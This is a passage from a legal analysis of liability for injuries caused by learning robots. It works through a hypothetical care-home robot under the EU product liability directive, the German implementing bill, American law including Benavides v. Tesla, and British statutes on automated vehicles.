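Article 9 disclosure can't recover a version that the robot has overwritten, and the directive doesn't make clear whether a court may treat failing to keep a copy as failing to disclose. If the robot lacked a logging function that the law requires, the visitor has a stronger claim, because the recitals treat this as a breach of a safety rule, and the court must then presume a defect. But the Machinery Regulation requires certain logs and no copy of the learned state, so a manufacturer can comply with it without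 keeping anything an expert could replay.

Article 9 applies to the parties to the case, so it doesn't cover complaints in the care home's files if she sues only the manufacturer. To get those, she would have to use Germany's general procedural rules, which allow a court to order third parties to produce documents.

Bernhardt wanted claimants to get evidence before a trial and to benefit from what market surveillance authorities already know. The directive leaves evidence before trial to national law, so Germany could go further without breaching it. Early access would be valuable in cases involving a learning robot, because evidence can be lost with each week of waiting.

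Businesses, by contrast, worry that disclosure will go too far. Julian Kulaga of the DIHK, the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce, told the hearing that a competitor could secretly fund a group claim to obtain trade secrets, such as the source code of AI robotics start-ups. Anyone who misused a disclosed secret would face a fine of up to 100,000 euros or up to a year in detention, but Kulaga argued that this would be little deterrent if the secret was worth more than the fine. DIHK (2026) calls for an "in camera" procedure, in which the court can examine a secret without showing it to the other side.

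The bill already protects trade secrets through more than penalties. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill as the federal government introduced it, lets a court apply trade secret law and restrict access to the secrets to a small group. That group must include at least one person from each side, which explains why the DIHK is not satisfied. Kulaga also expected an immense administrative burden, whereas the government estimated that disclosure would cost companies about 26,000 euros a year in total. That figure makes sense only if courts rarely order disclosure, and it can hardly include the cost of keeping records in case of a claim.

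In a case like the visitor's, the court could largely avoid the conflict by appointing an independent expert to replay the versions and report how often each made contact. Then neither the visitor nor anyone funding her claim would need to see the code.

### What the court may presume

The visitor still has to prove her case, but Article 10 contains five rebuttable presumptions that can help her.

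| What she shows | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer did not disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | Prove by other means that the robot was safe enough |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect | Dispute the breach, or prove that the robot was safe despite it |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | A defect | Show that the robot worked safely and something else caused the fall |
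| The robot is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | That the defect caused the damage | Prove that she would have fallen anyway |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot that drives straight into someone standing in a wide, otherwise empty corridor might also qualify. The visitor's accident is a less clear case, because the robot was doing what it had learned to do, and she may have moved.

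A broken hip is a typical result of a robot passing people too closely, so the presumption of a causal link would help the claimant once she had established the defect. The directive does not make clear whether this presumption also applies when the court has only presumed the defect.

The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult matters most for learning machines. The recitals list machine learning as one source of complexity, and also any causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that the difficulty exists, but she doesn't have to prove it or explain how the robot's technology makes her case harder to prove.

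The directive also lowers the standard of proof. The lowest estimate from the replays is a 68% chance that the version as sold would have avoided the collision. That would probably not satisfy a German judge in a fault claim, but under Article 10 the visitor only has to show that the causal link is likely. The directive gives no percentage, but 68% should count as likely in the ordinary sense.

The manufacturer might argue from the replays that proof was not excessively difficult. But it would be odd if a claimant lost the presumption because an expert had obtained some evidence. The presumption applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", so the question is whether she still faces excessive difficulty after seeing the records. Uncertainty about how accurately a simulator represents a learned model seems a good example of such difficulty.

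Bellinghausen, who has represented only companies in his 30 years of product liability work, supported making claims over software easier to prove because consumers can't look inside an AI system. But he worried about applying the presumptions to every product. If an artificial hip fails in someone who runs marathons, he argued, the manufacturer will find it very hard to prove that the hip was sound. It might settle before a court has examined the facts, and insurance premiums and prices would rise, as he says they have in the United States.

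The European Parliament and Council say they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, so a claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Bellinghausen's concern is most convincing for products that keep no record of how people use them. A robot manufacturer that has archived its versions can replay the accident and may show that the robot would have hit the visitor without the learned change. A manufacturer that has archived nothing will struggle to show this, although archiving would have cost it little.

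### When the defect arises after the sale

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence is reasonable when, for example, a garage damages a car's brakes after the car is sold. The manufacturer of the care home's robot would try the same defence, because the robot kept half a metre away from people when it was new.

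The defence is not available if the defect is due to one of the following and this was within the manufacturer's control:

- a related digital service;
- software, including updates;
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification of the product.

The answer is easy with fleet learning, because the manufacturer sends every robot the new version, but harder with on-device learning. Nobody sent the care home's robot anything on that night in June, so the manufacturer could argue that it neither made nor approved the change to 0.3 m, which the robot produced from its own runs in a building the manufacturer had never seen.

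This argument is weak because of how control is defined. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, consents to someone else making them, or can supply updates. If the manufacturer could have sent the robot an update in June, it still had control then. Selling a robot designed to change itself also looks very much like authorising those changes in advance.

The recitals support the same conclusion. The European Parliament and Council explain there that a manufacturer should still be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it comes from software the manufacturer controls, including learning algorithms and updates. A manufacturer controls software that it supplies itself, and this one supplied the learning software with the robot.

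The German bill makes the step even simpler, because a manufacturer that can still supply updates loses the defence for any defect due to software. In its explanation of the bill, the German government expressly mentions damage from AI systems that can continue to learn. On-device learning therefore very probably falls under the exception, although courts have not yet ruled on this and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

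The manufacturer would have the best chance of escaping liability if the robot had no connection, learned alone and couldn't receive updates. The manufacturer's control would then depend entirely on having supplied and authorised the learning software. But the visitor could avoid a dispute over control by relying on the limit that was already missing when the robot was sold. Removing the connection would also be a poor way to escape liability, because the manufacturer could no longer correct a robot that had learned something dangerous.

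She probably doesn't need the exception for substantial modifications. The Machinery Regulation's definition applies to machinery, and it excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. If a manufacturer describes its learning plan broadly so that few changes count as substantial, she can use that description as evidence that it authorised whatever the robot learned.

The model supplier has its own defence against liability if the defect is attributable to the robot's design or to the robot manufacturer's instructions. The supplier could use this defence if the manufacturer had told it to reward only punctual deliveries. The defence would be harder to use if the supplier's model did not keep to a distance limit that the manufacturer had asked for.

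A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that its device was officially approved. Compliance with a legal requirement is a defence only if it caused the defect, and no law requires a robot to pass people at 0.3 m.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective and uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance of the research.

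The relevant period lasts as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer could still update the care home's robot in June 2027, it has to take account of what researchers knew by then about how such robots fail, not only what they knew in February.

The defence would almost certainly fail in the visitor's case, because measuring how closely a robot passes people requires no advanced science.

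The defence is stronger when a robot learns something bizarre, as in the earlier example of a robot that speeds up when it hears the dinner bell. Perhaps no available test would have revealed that habit. But the defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, and the visitor can describe the defect as the lack of a speed limit near people, which engineers have long known how to discover. So the more generally a court describes the defect, the less the defence protects the manufacturer, much as with foreseeability in a negligence claim.

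States can exclude this defence. They may keep an existing exclusion if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions, but only if these are limited to specific categories of products, justified by the public interest and proportionate. A state that wants a new exclusion must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion.

The German bill lets robot manufacturers keep the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. It excludes this defence for certain genetically modified products if the defect results from the genetic engineering and the manufacturer holds the approval to sell them. Germany could later propose a similar rule for learning machines that work near vulnerable people. Manufacturers could then no longer argue that an unusual learned behaviour was undiscoverable, but they would also have to pay for risks that testing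 could not have revealed. The case for the rule is strongest if accidents caused by such behaviour prove common enough for manufacturers to insure against them.

### Deadlines

The visitor has three years to sue from the day she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company she can hold liable. She knew about her injury at once, but she may not learn that the robot's behaviour had changed until an expert examines it, so the period may start later. It would still be safest to sue by June 2030, three years after the accident.

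Claims also have a final deadline of ten years after the robot reached the market, which is February 2037, or 25 years for injuries whose symptoms are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but ordinary updates don't. If the June change counted as substantial, the deadline would move to June 2037.

For a learning robot, the evidence will usually be lost before the three-year period for suing ends. The Machinery Regulation protects the robot's safety data for one year, so the data could lawfully be deleted two years before that deadline.

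### If the care home had switched off updates

Suppose the manufacturer noticed similar close passes elsewhere and, three days after the June change, sent every customer an update that restored the half-metre minimum. The care home had switched off updates, so its robot never installed this one.

Under the recitals, a manufacturer is not liable for the lack of a safety update that it offered and the owner failed to install. But the visitor could answer that her injury also came from the shorter distance the robot had learned and from the missing limit. The manufacturer had supplied the software that learned this distance and had sold the robot without a limit.

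Under the directive, the care home's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the visitor, because a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to an injured person on the ground that someone else contributed to the damage. It can do so if the injured person was careless, for example if she owned the robot and failed to install the update, but the visitor had no say in the care home's settings.

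The manufacturer might also argue that its control ended when the care home switched off updates. The definition of control refers to the ability to supply an update, and it is unclear whether a manufacturer still has that ability when the customer refuses to install one. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't excuse a defect that was present at the sale. Manufacturers can expect some customers to block updates, just as they can expect connections to fail, and under the recitals a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection. A sensible design would stop the robot from learning whenever it can't receive corrections.

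### If the care home had retrained the robot

Suppose instead that a technician at the care home had retrained the robot to speed up deliveries, using outside tools and without asking the manufacturer, and that the new version passed people at 0.3 m.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is liable as its manufacturer. Under this rule, the visitor could claim from the care home without proving carelessness, but she would have to overcome several objections.

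The home could deny that the change was substantial. Retraining that removes a safe distance clearly increases the risk, but experts could disagree about whether it also requires new protective measures of the kind the Machinery Regulation specifies.

Consent could also be in dispute. If the manufacturer had supplied a teaching function and the technician had used it as intended, the manufacturer would have authorised the change. Merely making retraining technically possible is probably not consent, since the directive's recitals take that position on connecting outside components. The German bill makes the modifier liable only if it acted without the manufacturer's "Einverständnis" (roughly, agreement). In *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), a response to an earlier draft, the digital industry association Bitkom objected that "Einverständnis"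 is not a legal term and asked for the directive's own wording. A manufacturer whose manual neither allows nor forbids retraining would have good reason to want a clearer rule.

The care home could also argue that it never put the robot into service, because the directive uses that phrase only for a product that was not on the market before its first use, and this robot had been on the market since February. The visitor could reply that a substantially modified product counts as new, so the robot's first run after the retraining was its first use. Her reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since otherwise an operator could rebuild a machine for its own use without ever being liable for it as a manufacturer.

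Even if the care home counted as a manufacturer, it could avoid liability by proving that the defect was related to a part it had not changed. This defence might cover worn brakes, but it would not cover the passing distance.

The original manufacturer would normally have a good defence in arguing that the defect arose later and that somebody else caused it. But under a literal reading of the German bill, it could lose that defence because it could still supply updates and the defect was due to software, regardless of who had trained the software. A court may well consider that result unfair and require a link between the manufacturer and the change. Even then, the manufacturer could be liable if it had sold a care robot that let any technician remove the minimum distance, with no warning or lock.

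The visitor may therefore have to sue both the manufacturer and the care home before she knows which is liable. In Germany the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs, so a claim against the wrong one could use up part of her 60,000 euros.

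## Claiming from the manufacturer in the United States and Britain

Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can remain liable for software it can still update. American and British law have no equivalent rule, so someone injured in Florida or England by a robot that learned something dangerous has to claim under rules meant for products that were finished when they left the factory.

### The main American claims

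Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. An injured person usually brings several claims against the manufacturer at once.

| Claim | What the injured person has to show | How learning after the sale complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect: consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use | People have few settled expectations about how a robot should change |
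| Design defect: risks against benefits | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product was not reasonably safe | The better design may be a limit on learning, not a different way of moving |
| Failure to warn | Reasonable warnings or instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The manufacturer may discover the danger only after the sale |
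| Negligence | The manufacturer was careless, and this caused the injury | The carelessness may lie in how it tested, monitored or updated the robot later |

Florida courts use both design tests, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed in support of Tesla. Neither test formally requires proof of carelessness, but asking whether a better design was reasonable is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

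A learning robot's earlier behaviour can be useful evidence that a safer design was feasible, which claimants often struggle to prove. The care home's robot, for example, kept half a metre away from people when it was new. The manufacturer could reply that the robot was slower then, and the jury would have to weigh the lost speed against the injuries avoided.

The manufacturer could also argue that the robot had changed after it was sold. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law from 1965, applies strict liability to products that reach the user "without substantial change". This protects the maker of a saw if a factory later removes the guard. The argument is much less convincing for a robot that the manufacturer designed to change, because the robot had the learning procedure and lacked the limit from the first day. With fleet learning,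 the manufacturer makes the change itself, and the visitor could challenge the update as a design decision.

Under a Florida statute, courts judge a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product, not when the injury happened. It is unclear how this applies to a robot built in February that receives a new model in June. If the February date counts, the manufacturer can disregard anything researchers discovered between then and June, whereas the EU directive would hold it to the knowledge available in June.

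### Warnings and updates after the sale

Many American courts accept that a manufacturer may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers later. Under the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998, this depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
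- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

The manufacturer of a connected robot can easily meet the second and third conditions, because it knows its customers and can message them. The first is harder to meet when the robot learns on the device, because the manufacturer may never see what one robot has learned. The visitor would then have to argue that the manufacturer should have been checking.

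American law requires repairs in fewer cases. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. This rule makes less sense when a manufacturer can correct every robot overnight than it did when a manufacturer had to trace thousands of machines and send out mechanics. Courts have not settled whether the ability to send an update creates a duty to send it.

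### Is software a product?

Strict product liability traditionally covers tangible goods. A robot clearly qualifies, and the software installed in it when it is sold is part of the robot. The dispute over whether software alone counts as a product matters more for the supplier of the control model, which may have delivered only a file, and for updates sent after the sale.

American courts have differed on whether software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. A model that steers a robot seems closer to the second case, because the visitor objects to how the model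 moved the robot.

Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal claims for defective design and failure to warn. A business that uses an AI system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers disclose certain information. Neither bill has become law, and each will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

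Senators from both parties also want the makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern is cyberattacks, so a law written to address those might not help someone injured by a robot.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

In the leading recent American case, which concerned driver assistance, a jury had to decide how to divide responsibility between a careless user and the manufacturer of a partly automated car. Nobody showed that the car had learned anything by itself.

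On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering and required him to keep watching the road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h), while the car continued to steer.

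The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked car and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before the collision. At that speed, the Tesla was then about 46 metres from the point of impact.

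McGee admitted that he had not been looking. The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), which would have given an attentive driver about 11 seconds. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, including one on that trip. After a strikeout he often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

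### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but sent defective design and failure to warn to a jury, according to Midpage (2025). The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three further features:

- geofencing, to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for;
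- a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The manual restricted the automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The road safety agency NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that its name could lead people to trust it too much.

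Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not named a car with all three features. But since 2017 General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. Two of the features were therefore feasible, even if not yet standard.

The braking theory was weaker. One of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have engaged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for no reason and be hit from behind.

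A late warning might not have helped either. In a reconstruction shown to the jury, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead, less than two seconds before impact. Drivers in Liang and colleagues' research needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over. Geofencing would have switched off the automatic steering long before the crash, but the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings conceded that McGee could still have dropped his phone and looked down. She also thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because the system would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

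### The missing crash data

In May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for its crash data, particularly the "snapshot", a package of data that would show what the car's systems had detected. Tesla produced camera footage and logs but said it could not find a snapshot.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the data was found. The car had sent a snapshot of it to Tesla moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, whom the plaintiffs had hired, strongly opposed this because an automatic update could destroy the evidence. Working from a forensic copy, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation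 that Tesla had received it.

Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused it of a deliberate cover-up and asked the judge to decide the case in their favour. Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found negligence but not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. At the trial a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" and argued that the snapshot helped its case by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

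The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computers. If a learning robot had stayed in service for those five years, the version running on the day of the accident would almost certainly be gone.

### The verdict

Fortune (2025) reports that carmakers developing self-driving features watched the case closely because they feared juries would also blame them for accidents caused by reckless drivers. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

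McGee, the driver, had already settled separately. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla does not have to cover his 67%. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the injured people full compensation whatever the driver's share, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The victims were bystanders, which mattered because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

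Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

Tesla's appeal, No. 26-10858, was still pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

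Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash and that carmakers do not insure everyone against reckless drivers. The Chamber adds that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight and penalised Tesla for offering a safety feature, since nobody would have demanded geofencing or a driver camera in a car without Autopilot. It expects such verdicts to discourage innovation. The plaintiffs maintain that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla released it before it was safe.

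The Chamber's point about cars without Autopilot is not fully persuasive, because a car that steers itself makes it easier for the driver to look away. Its manufacturer has created a risk that an ordinary car does not pose in the same way. Tesla's argument about causation is stronger, because nobody can know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. But an accident can have more than one cause, and the jury assigned most of the responsibility to McGee.

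Tesla says that the danger of not watching the road was obvious and that it warned drivers repeatedly. The plaintiffs say the warnings were inadequate, and McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla also wants a new trial because the jury heard about the missing data, other crashes and Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, evidence that Tesla considers irrelevant and prejudicial.

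The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that courts cannot award them when a manufacturer met industry standards, tried to reduce the risk and was not mainly responsible. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

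If the courts allow punitive damages at all, the amount will depend partly on how they calculate the legal limit. Florida law limits punitive damages in such a case to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom calculated that limit from the full $129 million, so the $200 million award was well within it. Tesla and its supporters count only Tesla's share of the $129 million, and also argue that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no higher than that share.

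| If the appeals court | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Applies the threefold limit to Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Removes punitive damages only | None | $42.57 million |

Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of manufacturers of advanced driving systems in future cases died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

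### What the verdict means for learning machines

Tesla used a form of fleet learning, improving Autopilot with data from its customers. But the plaintiffs did not blame the crash on a learned change or a bad update, so the case doesn't settle when such a change makes a product defective. The verdict also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a trial.

It does show that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly liable for failing to limit how people use a machine, even when the user behaved much worse. The same reasoning could apply to a manufacturer that failed to limit what its robot could learn. The 23 strikeouts also show that if a manufacturer collects data recording a danger and does little about it, plaintiffs can use the data as evidence that the company knew.

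### Britain: the Consumer Protection Act 1987

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes a manufacturer strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product. Britain passed it to carry out the EU's 1985 directive and kept it after leaving the EU, so the new directive's rules on software and learning don't apply. A product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, without the new directive's presumptions.

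The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, including components. Software already installed when a robot is sold is part of the robot, but it is uncertain whether a downloaded update counts as a product. Courts have disagreed about whether downloaded software is "goods", though in a dispute about a sales agent's pay, not product liability. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2018 that it was not, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the same case in 2021 that it was.

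Timing is a bigger obstacle because the court considers what people could expect when the manufacturer supplied the product. The manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect did not exist then, and it can also rely on the limits of scientific knowledge at that time. The new directive extends these dates when the manufacturer can still update the machine, but the Act does not.

The Act may therefore work worst where the manufacturer had the most control. If a robot learns on its own, the injured person can argue that it was defective from the start because nothing limited its learning. But if the manufacturer sends a dangerous update to a robot that was safe when sold, the original robot may have had no defect, and the update may not count as a product.

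Negligence law offers an injured person some help, because a manufacturer's duty of care does not end at the sale. In 1978 an English court held British Leyland liable after a wheel came off an Austin Allegro. The company had known about similar failures and had not recalled the cars. A manufacturer that ignored reports of its robots passing too close to people could also be liable, but the injured person would have to prove carelessness.

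The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, began a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of doubts about software and AI. It planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026. Final recommendations and legislation would have to follow, so the present Act will probably still govern a robot sold in February 2027. Britain has separate statutes for self-driving vehicles, but they do not cover a delivery robot inside a care home.

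### The care home claim in Florida and England

In Florida, the visitor's best claim would be for defective design. She could argue that the robot should have had a limit on learning, and cite its original half-metre distance as evidence that a safer design was feasible. The replays would probably satisfy the civil standard of proof, since even the lowest estimate gave the original version a 68% chance of avoiding the collision.

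She might still have to collect from two defendants. If the jury found the manufacturer 60% responsible and the care home 40%, the manufacturer would owe her 36,000 of her 60,000 euros, and she would have to recover the other 24,000 from the care home. Legal costs could be a more serious problem, because each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers, and expert replays could use up much of an award this small. Punitive damages could make the case worth bringing, because Florida caps them at $500,000 or three times the compensation, whichever is greater. But she would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Failing to measure the passing distance probably isn't enough, though ignoring repeated reports of injuries might be.

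In England, she would make the same argument about the missing limit, because that defect would have existed when the robot was supplied. If the court agreed that people are entitled to expect such a limit in a care robot, the manufacturer would owe her the full sum, even if the care home was also at fault. She could ask for documents before starting the case, and if she lost, the rules on costs would usually protect her from paying the manufacturer's lawyers.

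Her position in England would be worse if the 0.3 m distance had come from a fleet update. She would probably have to rely on negligence and prove that the manufacturer should have tested how closely the new version passed people. She could probably prove this in the care home accident, because the manufacturer tested only delivery times. But she might recover nothing if the manufacturer had tested the update carefully and still missed the danger.

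## Deciding in advance who pays, and dividing the loss

A legislature can decide who will pay before any accident, so the injured person doesn't have to find out what the machine learned or who made the mistake. Germany and Britain have done this for self-driving vehicles. Their rules don't cover the care home's robot, but similar rules could.

### Germany: the keeper pays

In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle must pay for injuries and property damage that its operation causes, even if nobody was careless. The keeper is roughly the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense and decides how to use it. The main exception is force majeure, an overwhelming event from outside. Technical defects and errors in the automation generally don't qualify, because they belong to the vehicle's own operating risk, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's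 research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). If a car learned to pass cyclists too closely and hit one, its keeper would therefore have to pay. A cyberattack is harder to classify, since it comes from outside but works through the vehicle's own software.

Every vehicle must have liability insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. The driver of an ordinary car is also liable unless he proves that he was careful.

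A 2021 law created the role of "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. The supervisor monitors the vehicle from outside, can approve manoeuvres and can switch off its self-driving function in an emergency. She is liable only if the injured person proves that she breached her monitoring duties intentionally or carelessly. This seems fair, because she can see only what her screen shows. The keeper has to maintain the vehicle regularly and check it every day before it sets off, which can reveal a worn tyre but probably not a change in the vehicle's learned behaviour since the last check.

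The law caps the keeper's strict liability for injuries caused by automated driving at 10 million euros, twice the ordinary limit. That is ample when one pedestrian is hurt, but it might not cover everyone's injuries if a full bus crashes.

The system protects victims well, but insurers have trouble recovering the cost from the manufacturer. The research service reports that their claims are often slow and often fail, because they can't prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the vehicle's data. The keeper's side then bears the cost of a software fault it couldn't have corrected, and the manufacturer has less reason to prevent the next one. The new EU product liability directive may help, because anyone who has legally taken over an injured person's claim can also sue under it. An insurer that has paid a victim could ask for disclosure and rely on the presumptions about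 defects.

Courts have had little chance to test these rules on driverless vehicles. As of 27 April 2026, no vehicle in Germany had the operating permit that the 2021 law requires, although many cities were running trials.

The care home could not be liable in this way for its robot. German traffic law has long exempted most vehicles that can't go faster than 20 km/h, and a delivery robot moves at walking pace.

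### Britain: the insurer pays first

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place in Great Britain. The injured person does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and people in the car are covered too. If the law exempts a vehicle from insurance, as it does for some public bodies, the owner pays instead. The Act applies only to vehicles officially listed as able to drive themselves safely and lawfully.

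The insurer's duty has several limits:

- It doesn't cover damage to the vehicle itself, to goods it is carrying for payment or to property in the insured person's care.
- Compensation for property damage has an upper limit, the same as for compulsory motor insurance.
- An injured person who was partly at fault receives less.
- The person in charge of the vehicle receives nothing if the accident was wholly due to their own carelessness in letting it drive itself at the wrong time.

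The policy may exclude or limit payment for the insured person's own injuries if they made software changes that the policy prohibits, or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. The insurer must still pay an injured cyclist, but it can recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. It is unclear how these rules apply to a car that learns from its owner's driving. An owner who brakes late may teach the car to do the same, but that is hardly a software alteration "made by the insured person" in the ordinary sense.

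Once the insurer has agreed on the compensation or a court has set it, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer. To recover the money, the insurer has to overcome the same legal obstacles the victim would have faced. If a dangerous update caused the accident, for example, the insurer may have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not cover the update. If the insurer can't prove this, the victim still gets paid promptly, but the insurer bears the cost instead of the manufacturer and eventually passes it on to other drivers through their premiums.

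### Britain: protecting the person in the driving seat

Britain has also decided who is accountable to the state for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. Section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the company that develops the vehicle or its software. The entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do its job. It is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the legal test for self-driving. This matters for a car that learns, because a vehicle that passed the test might fail it after an update.

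Injured people will still claim from insurers under the 2018 Act. The law firm CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the minister can also issue a redress notice to the entity if it breaks a requirement and road users suffer loss or "annoyance" as a result.

Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving, and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The protection doesn't cover offences involving the person's own condition, such as being drunk, or unpaid tolls. It ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't protect a person who deliberately interferes with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

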